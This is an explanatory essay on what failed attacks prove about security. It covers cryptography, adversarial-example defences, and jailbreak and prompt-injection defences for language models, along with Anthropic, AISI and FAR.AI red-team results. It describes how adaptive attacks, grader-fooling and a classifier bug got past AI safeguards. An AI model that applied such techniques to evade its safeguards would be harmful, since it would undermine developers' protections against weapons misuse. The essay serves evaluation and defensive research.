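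A decade of failed attacks on SIKE was a weaker test than it looked, because for most of that time nobody had tried the mathematics that eventually broke it. There had been a warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the extra points to attack some variants of the design, although his method did not work against the version people intended to use.

### Attacks that get part of the way

A record of failed attacks is more informative if the attackers knew the whole design, which they did not in many of the contests Schneier criticised. When a cipher is published, analysts can also report the resources their best attack needs, so everyone can see how far it is from being practical and how quickly attacks are improving.

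The 128-bit version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers test their attacks on versions with fewer rounds. In 2000 they could break seven rounds faster than by trying every key. They have since reduced the resources those attacks need, but their best published attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key. A count of failed attacks on AES would not show how close researchers have come to breaking it or how much their attacks have improved.

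In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, though the full cipher remained unbroken. Over a week, the model also helped one researcher weaken HAWK, an undeployed candidate for a NIST signature standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal because many new schemes were still under consideration. In the best case, he wrote, cryptographers would "gain real confidence" in the problems that AI failed to solve.

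A margin is most informative when attacks improve in small steps. Adding a round to a cipher, or a few digits to a number the attacker has to factor, increases the attacker's work by an amount researchers can estimate. But SIKE appeared to have a very large margin until one new idea removed it.

### Two factoring records in sixteen days

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring them, as Scientific American recounts. The prizes ended in 2007, but researchers kept using the list to measure progress. In 2020 they factored an 829-bit number, a record that stood for more than six years.

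Two people then broke the record in September 2026. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on idle graphics processors. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) calls this faster engineering, not a mathematical advance.

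The mathematics had been available for decades. According to the standard formula for the best published method, factoring an 896-bit number takes only about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. The six years without a new record were therefore little evidence of how hard the next numbers were to factor. They showed mainly that few people had the time, the machines and a reason to do the work. Once AI agents could do most of the programming, the record was broken twice in a month.

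People who judged RSA by how much work the best known attack takes had less reason to be surprised. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. By the standard formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one. US government rules had phased out 1024-bit keys by the end of 2013, when nobody had publicly factored one. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack these keys.

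By the same formula, a 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit number. More machines and better programming will not close that gap soon, but a better factoring method could. The formula does not estimate how likely anyone is to find one.

### A hypothesis that lasted 27 years

In October 2026 AI also refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, an assumption that many theoretical computer scientists had relied on. It concerns *3-SAT*, a logic problem whose input is a formula with n true-or-false variables. The formula is a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

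OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main factor in its running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so no value of c works. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic then published its own refutation.

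This record of failures had looked strong because researchers had used reductions to connect the hypothesis to many other problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. A sufficiently fast algorithm for any of those problems would have refuted the hypothesis, so 27 years of failure on each of them counted in its favour. But the failures were probably far from independent, as with Schneier's cryptanalysts.

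The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has almost no direct consequences for the ciphers that people use. The hypothesis is about worst-case hardness, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. A problem is hard in the worst case if every algorithm is slow on at least some inputs, but a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. If factoring were easy for all but one number in a billion, it would still be hard in the worst case, but RSA would be useless. The hypothesis therefore never guaranteed the security of AES or RSA.

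Attackers cannot use the new algorithm either. They could write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT formula, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large. The formula would also have far more variables than the key has bits, so trying every combination of variable values would be slower than trying every key.

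Theorems that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, although Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true. The hypothesis is also a prominent example of a false assumption that experts had failed to refute for decades, which matters to anyone who trusts other mathematical assumptions for that reason.

### Failures by a stronger attacker

The most useful failures of 2026 may be those of AI models. In November Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some structured lattice problems, but no better attack on unstructured ones. Several of NIST's post-quantum standards are based on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes the standards more efficient.

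In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found no present threat to the standards. At the sizes in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older ones, which are already far from practical. The attack matters because it means security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly with size than people had believed. CIRG expects further improvements, and recommends using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics.

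CIRG also considered the failure to find a better attack on unstructured lattices, together with new theoretical results, to be "meaningful evidence" for their security. That failure is more convincing than most because the same research did find an attack on a closely related problem. How much more convincing it is depends on how much work the models did on each problem.

Weeks later, on 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, a reminder that the public record can be out of date. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency did not specify the systems, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

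On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

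The companies defended their research with the traditional argument that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Yet the affected systems were already protecting the internet, and people trusted them partly because they had survived such attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government promptly but are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. So for some time, at least one system had a clean public record after somebody had found a weakness in it, and outsiders still cannot tell which one.

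## Why have machine-learning defences passed tests and then failed?

Researchers who design a machine-learning defence usually attack it themselves and publish once the attacks have failed. Between 2017 and 2025, other researchers re-tested four batches of these defences. Their results come close to directly measuring how often a defence that survived its designers' attacks can still be broken.

Most of the early work concerned *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. For example, a model might label a photograph of a dog as a truck after changes too small for people to see. Researchers study this on standard image collections such as MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

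The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, for a stated kind of attack and budget. Papers about images usually report accuracy under attack instead. This is the share of images the model still labels correctly after an attacker altered each one within a fixed limit, often about 3 per cent of the brightness range for each pixel.

### Thirty-two defences against adversarial examples

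By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew how it had been trained, and one who knew everything about it. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the attacker who was unaware of them. The attacker with full knowledge got past all ten, and on CIFAR-10 needed only changes too small to see.

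Two of the detectors caught about 98 per cent of altered digits when the attack did not target them. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the detector as well as the classifier, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 per cent larger. Their first adaptive attack on another detector failed, with the detector still catching 60 per cent of the altered pictures. They traced the failure to a fault in their own attack and wrote a new version that succeeded 98 per cent of the time. If they had stopped after the first version, the detector would have had a respectable record against an adaptive adversary.

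In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested all nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed, without a proof, to withstand an attacker with white-box access to everything except the random numbers that some defences draw while running. Six failed completely and one partially.

The claims for the other two defences held up, but those claims were modest. Both defences used *adversarial training*, in which developers generate adversarial examples and teach the model to label them correctly. One had 47 per cent accuracy under attack, and the other had 15 per cent under attacks limited to smaller changes. Their designers had reported the weakness accurately but had not removed it.

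Testing then improved. Hardly any designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They again had white-box access and stayed within the limits that each paper had set. All thirteen defences were weaker than their designers had claimed, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

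These are some of the figures from the 2018 and 2020 studies:

| Defence | Re-tested | Accuracy under attack, as published | Under a stronger adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
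| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 2020 | 55% | 37% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |

Some of the designers had stopped their attacks too early. The ensemble diversity paper ran its main attacks for ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran the same kind of attack with larger steps, and accuracy fell from 48 to 26 per cent. With 250 steps it fell to 10 per cent, and three repetitions reduced it to 7. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, reduced it to zero.

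### Hidden gradients

Most attacks on image models follow a *gradient*, which measures how strongly making each pixel slightly brighter would push the model towards or away from a wrong answer. The attack program changes the image slightly in the most damaging direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

Seven of the nine defences from 2018 disrupted the gradient that attacks follow, which can stop an attack without making the model any less vulnerable. Some turned smooth pixel values into steps. Others added randomness, so that the gradient pointed a different way each time, or passed the image through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues call the result *obfuscated gradients*.

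An attack that relies on the gradient will fail on a model without a usable gradient whether or not adversarial examples exist, so the likelihood ratio of the failure is close to 1. The defences' designers saw their attacks fail in this way and concluded that the model had become hard to fool. Once Athalye and colleagues had a usable approximation of the gradient, they found adversarial examples within the original limits.

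A hidden gradient can also make a model weaker. The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately breaks up the gradient and then adds adversarial training. Adversarial training depends on finding the model's weak points, and an attack with a useless gradient finds few of them. The combination was far weaker than adversarial training alone.

### An attack that cannot fail

Testers can often tell when an attack has failed because of a flaw in the attack itself. An attacker who can change a picture of a dog without limit can replace it with a picture of a truck, so an attack with no limit should always succeed, and one that fails is flawed.

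The paper that proposed the error-correcting codes defence reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same plain grey square. The model can give that square only one label, which would be right for about one picture in ten. The attack used in the test left accuracy far higher, so it had missed an obvious option. The paper presented the same results as evidence that the defence was not hiding its gradient.

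Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- A larger limit on the changes does not make the attack much more successful.
- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- Random changes find adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- An attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can.

The published results for thermometer encoding showed the last of these. Accuracy was 80 per cent under the white-box attack, but 67 per cent when the designers reused adversarial examples made for another model. A white-box attacker could have reused them too, so by the paper's own figures, accuracy against such an attacker was at most 67 per cent.

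These checks can show that an attack was bad, but an attack that passes them may still be bad. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving the attacks that broke earlier defences is therefore only a first check, and they advise designing a new attack for each defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face two related threats. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider redirects the model by planting instructions in material it reads, such as an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences against these threats. The paper came out in October 2025 and later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

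Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in earlier tests, but those tests usually used fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks with small budgets. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2 to 96 per cent, and the rates against two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, reached 98 and 100 per cent.

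For seven of the prompt-injection defences, Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack with an automated search that learned from its earlier attempts. They used 80 test cases and several underlying models, including these two:

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
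| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence. A designer who tested a new defence on that model would have counted 80 failures and, by the zero-failure formula, put the success rate below 3.7 per cent, even if the defence did nothing. The adaptive figures are more informative because they show that Spotlighting and PIGuard made attacks on this model harder, at least within the budget.

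The search had a small budget of at most 800 queries to the system per test case. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. A separate attack, which trained a language model to attack better, used 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

People and the search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person broke each of the 29, while the search broke 69 per cent of them. Yet most submissions failed, and in one challenge, where Prompt Sandwiching defended GPT-5 Mini, 0.2 per cent succeeded. At that rate, 520 independent submissions would have a 35 per cent chance of all failing. Many entrants were beginners or sent the same thing repeatedly, so the success rate per submission is a poor measure of what the best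 entrants could do.

Hidden gradients are not the main reason that defences for language models pass tests and then fail. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that automated attacks on image models reliably found the worst cases, and did so better than people. Text cannot change by tiny amounts as a pixel can, so gradients are much less useful, and in 2025 people still found better attacks on language models than programs did. An automated attack may therefore fail on a language model even if nobody has hidden the gradients.

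The scoring can also go wrong. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a strong attack may fool the judge along with the target, so a successful attack is recorded as a failure. In the extreme case that Rando and colleagues describe, a defence blocks every answer that the judge would label harmful, so the judge can never record a successful attack.

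### Past failures as a prior

Between them, the four studies re-tested 44 defences and found that 42 were weaker than published. If a new defence resembles those, a buyer can start from a probability of about 95 per cent that its claims are too high. A pass in its designers' own tests is no reason to lower that estimate, because all 44 had passed such tests too.

Suppose an independent team now attacks the defence and fails. If the team had a 90 per cent chance of breaking a weak defence and no chance of reporting a break of a strong one, failure is one tenth as likely if the defence is weak as if it is strong. The odds that the defence is weak therefore fall from 21:1 to 2.1:1, which is still a 68 per cent probability.

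If a second, equally good team also fails, and its chance of success doesn't depend on what the first team missed, the probability falls to 17 per cent. But if the second team thinks much like the first and would find only half of the weaknesses the first team missed, the probability falls only to about 51 per cent.

The 95 per cent depends on which defences the researchers chose to test. Carlini and Wagner took the first papers to appear, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they selected, so neither study picked its cases after seeing the results. But Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed security only against attackers who could not see inside the model. Nasr and colleagues skipped a group of designs, naming three, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. If all six of these defences had withstood attack,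 the failure rate would be 42 out of 50, or 84 per cent. After one failed campaign by the same team, the probability of weakness would then be 34 per cent instead of 68.

Researchers who fail to break a defence also have less to publish, so known failure rates are probably too high. But most of the image defences had passed review at leading conferences, so the average unpublished defence may be worse. The 42 failures were not independent, since hidden gradients alone explain seven of them. Some were only partial, so a buyer who cares about total failure should start from a lower failure rate.

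### A hundred thousand noisy copies

Suppose a tester adds random noise to a photograph of a cat 100,000 times, and a classifier labels every noisy copy "cat". For an ordinary classifier, this is little evidence about attackers, just as a trillion random tries were little evidence about the secret 64-bit input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that with one change to the classifier, the same 100,000 results give a guarantee against every small alteration, including those nobody has thought of.

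*Randomized smoothing* builds a new classifier out of an existing one. The new classifier gives a picture whichever label the old one gives most often to noisy copies of it. The noise changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To change the new classifier's answer, an attacker has to change the most common label among the noisy copies, which is much harder than finding one picture that the old classifier mislabels.

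Let p be the share of noisy copies that the old classifier labels "cat". The size of an attacker's alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Think of each picture as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original, and the attacker's alteration moves the whole cloud without changing its shape.
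2. A share 1 − p of the original cloud lies in the region that the old classifier labels "not cat". The attacker needs at least half of the moved cloud to lie there.
3. Nobody knows the shape of that region, so the proof assumes the worst one, which gains the most from the move. With this kind of noise, the gain at any point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of the move. The worst region is therefore everything beyond a flat wall at right angles to the move.
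4. Along that direction the cloud is an ordinary bell curve. The wall must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original picture, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that has a share p of a bell curve below it.
5. Until the centre of the cloud reaches the wall, more than half of the cloud is still on the "cat" side.

The answer therefore cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than the radius

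R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

If the remaining copies are split among several other labels, the full theorem gives a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the shares of the labels alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than the theorem's, because a classifier with a flat decision boundary can produce the same shares and fail just beyond it.

The tester cannot calculate p exactly, but the zero-failure formula, a case of Clopper–Pearson, gives a bound. If all 100,000 copies agree, then at 99.9 per cent confidence the share with any other label is below

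1 − 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.00007

so p is at least 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.9. An attacker could use up that allowance by changing 1,000 pixel values by about 15 of 255 brightness levels each. The noise is far larger. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels its total size is typically about 194, a hundred times the radius, so it drowns out the attacker's change.

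This works for two reasons that usually don't apply to other records of failed attacks. First, the tester draws the noise herself, so the samples are independent and come from a known source, and no attacker can influence them. Second, the theorem connects those samples to every alteration within the radius. An adaptive attacker therefore gains nothing inside the radius by studying the classifier, unless the sampling was misleading. The chance of that is at most one in a thousand for each picture, so someone who can submit many thousands of pictures might still obtain a few false guarantees.

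Taking more samples increases the radius only slowly. At the same confidence, 1,000 copies that all agree give a radius of 2.46σ, 100,000 give 3.81σ and 10 million give 4.83σ. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 19 per cent at 2 and 12 per cent at 3. Without any attack, the classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right 67 per cent of the time and the one for a radius of 3 only 44 per cent.

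The guarantee also applies to only one measure of change. Rotating a picture slightly leaves it looking the same to a person but can alter thousands of pixels, easily enough to take it outside the radius.

### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers call a guarantee of this kind *certified robustness*. It is far from a general solution. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even robustness to small changes in pictures was largely unsolved after a decade of work. Much of the recent research aims to produce certificates with less computation or to apply them elsewhere.

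The computation required is a serious obstacle, because the tester has to run the classifier thousands of times for every picture. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to predict the result in a single run, and certifies nearly as many pictures as the full procedure. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes for the full certificate that need less computation. Such shortcuts can weaken the guarantee. *RRISE* adjusts its predictions by a statistical method that normally guarantees correctness on average, over inputs like those used to set it up, so the guarantee may not hold for inputs an attacker chooses.

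*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to a language model that detects break-ins in network traffic. In every comparison, the system withstood more attacks than its certificate guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the measured figure leaves out inputs that the system misclassified before any attack. The attacks were also made for a different model, and Tramèr and colleagues found that such attacks are often weak. The certificate may therefore underestimate the system's robustness by less than these results suggest.

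There is no comparable theorem for jailbreaks. An attacker can send a language model any text, so a guarantee that covers only small changes to an input would not be enough, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Some systems, including those that Nasr and colleagues left out, are designed in a way that gives some protection against prompt injection. They fix their list of actions before reading any untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a new action. But they can only do jobs that they can plan without knowing what the email says.

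## What do red-team counts say about language-model safeguards?

No theorem covers jailbreaks, so developers of language models rely on *red teaming*, authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers. These separate models check users' inputs and Claude's answers, and block apparent help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company mainly wants them to prevent a *universal jailbreak*, one strategy that gets a language model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. A trick that works on one question is much less dangerous, because an untrained person would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon.

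### Nothing in two months, then a break within a week

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test, a bug bounty. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. An answer passed if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which passed on all ten questions.

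This clean record depended on how Anthropic counted. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, although Sharma and colleagues think many of the answers exploited the marking scheme and were less useful than their scores suggest. Another report seemed at first to be a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, so Anthropic did not count it. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker could also have used the error.

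Anthropic usually puts the red-teaming effort at more than 3,000 hours. The best estimate from usage logs is 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues calibrated this estimate on participants' self-reported hours and warn that it may be too high.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and sent more than 300,000 messages. Exactly 339 people passed the first of the eight levels, so the count probably leaves out people who didn't pass it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal.

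The two tests differed in several ways:

- **The system.** The prototype in the bounty refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it useless as a product. The demo presumably used the updated version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more than Claude without classifiers.
- **The feedback.** For most of the bounty, participants got one retry after learning which answers had passed. In the demo, an automatic grader judged every answer at once.
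- **The prize.** The demo began without one. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 for passing all levels and $20,000 for doing so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000 to the four winners.

The break may therefore be due to a more permissive system, better feedback or different people.

### One discovery per 3,700 hours

It may also be due to chance. Suppose that nothing had changed between the tests, and that universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

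e^(−T/3,700)

For 3,000 hours this is 0.44, and for 4,720 hours it is 0.28. The two results are compatible, so the first is not proof of a much stronger system. A single discovery also leaves the rate very uncertain, with an exact 95 per cent interval from one discovery per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

A constant rate is doubtful, however, because people build on what they have learned. If a hundred people each work for one hour, none of them will get as far as one person who works for a hundred hours. Participants averaged about 16 hours each in the bounty, based on the 3,000-hour figure, and 11 in the demo.

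All four successes in the demo came in the last two days of the week, which also suggests a rising rate. If the hours had been spread evenly over the week and every hour had been equally productive, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 1 in 150. But Anthropic gives no breakdown of hours by day, and the prizes may have attracted more effort towards the end. If half the hours fell in the last two days, the chance is 1 in 16, which is much weaker evidence.

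### Four more systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounty tests of four systems. It calls an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it draws answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions, and universal if it does so on all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
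|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first bounty would not have had a clean record by a similar standard either, because nine of its reports passed on more than six questions out of ten.

The production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calls it substantially more robust than its predecessors. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but also the smallest test. If it were as weak as the last generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. If it were as weak as the two-stage version, they would produce one or none 48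 per cent of the time. The lack of a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence of improvement, because at the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce none about a third of the time.

Anthropic again changed the rules for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, gave participants practice questions with marking schemes, and replaced four of the eight questions. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, which counts in favour of the newer systems. The new questions could have made the task easier or harder.

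The 1,736 hours are also less impressive when counted in campaigns. The four universal jailbreaks of the last generation took 27 hours on average to find, and the one against the next system took 100. At most 17 campaigns of 100 hours fit into the total. If all 17 had failed, the zero-failure bound on the success rate of such a campaign would still be 16 per cent. The real number of 100-hour campaigns was probably much lower, since many participants must have stopped sooner.

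The zero for the two-stage version applies only to the bounty. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 569,000 attempts by bounty participants were poor evidence of what those experts could do.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) reported a similar result for classifiers in use. It tested one automated attack on three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, with 25 harmful biology requests. Depending on the model, between 92 and 100 per cent of the exchanges got past Anthropic's latest classifier, and the models lost less than 5 per cent of their capability. The classifier may have changed since the 1,736-hour test, but within months of a report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a well-equipped attacker had a method that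 worked on nearly every request in the sample.

### How long an expert needs

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found one in every system it tested. Between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

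This is more informative than another count of failures, because a success gives an estimate of the effort required, not just a lower bound. It also shows how much skill matters. The institute does not name the models, so its figures cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's. Still, a few hours of an expert's time may well test a system more severely than thousands of hours from people of mixed skill.

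However, the time it takes to break a model varies a good deal by luck. Suppose each of the two times came from a single discovery, and discoveries occur at random at a constant rate. If the models were equally strong, the second would still take at least 40 times as long to break as the first in one comparison out of 41. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise, unless the institute picked the most striking pair from many. The institute warns that progress is not universal and that safeguards vary greatly between developers and types of request.

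Seven hours is also only the time taken for the first break. A person who has the finished jailbreak can use it in minutes, just as Hobbs could open the Bramah lock three times in an hour once he knew how.

Buyers can't assume that more capable models will be harder to jailbreak. Davies found that general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes the improvement in resistance to developers' work on safeguards.

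### Two models that held

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, instead estimates the attacker's cost in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak components, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 fixed attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in any one area.

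| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the last two models "held". The same attacks had broken two other models hundreds of times, so this was a much better test than one that had never broken anything. But "held" means only that, in one week of July, an automatic grader scored none of the 1,500 attacks at 75 per cent or higher in any area.

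The $14,200 is a zero-failure bound converted into money. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where they also found no universal jailbreak. The figure therefore reflects the size of the test, and would have been higher if they had tried more attacks without success. It is also a bound on the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200 and the search were random, an attacker with a tenth of that money would still succeed about 10 per cent of the time.

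For models that were jailbroken, the estimated cost depends on the assumed attacker. In cyber, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found gives $24 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend $206 by testing each candidate cheaply and confirming the promising ones, or $954 by skipping the cheap test. These figures all assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

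The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so the 1,000 random attacks covered about one in 100,000 of them. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 per cent of all combinations, or about 300,000, could be universal jailbreaks.

When people checked a sample, they found that the grader had also missed 24 per cent of the real successes overall and 33 per cent of those in biology. If those misses fell at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent on average and usually fall short of the mark. Ten expert attacks did pass the mark in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3, so it was reachable. People also checked 200 responses from older Claude and GPT models and found no successes, so the grader is unlikely to have missed many there. Still, a zero from this test is weaker evidence of security in biology than it appears.

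The most important limit is that none of the attacks could adapt. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from the target's replies because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. They note that such methods can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks achieve little. The excluded methods include the automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers in the May study. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well against fixed attacks.

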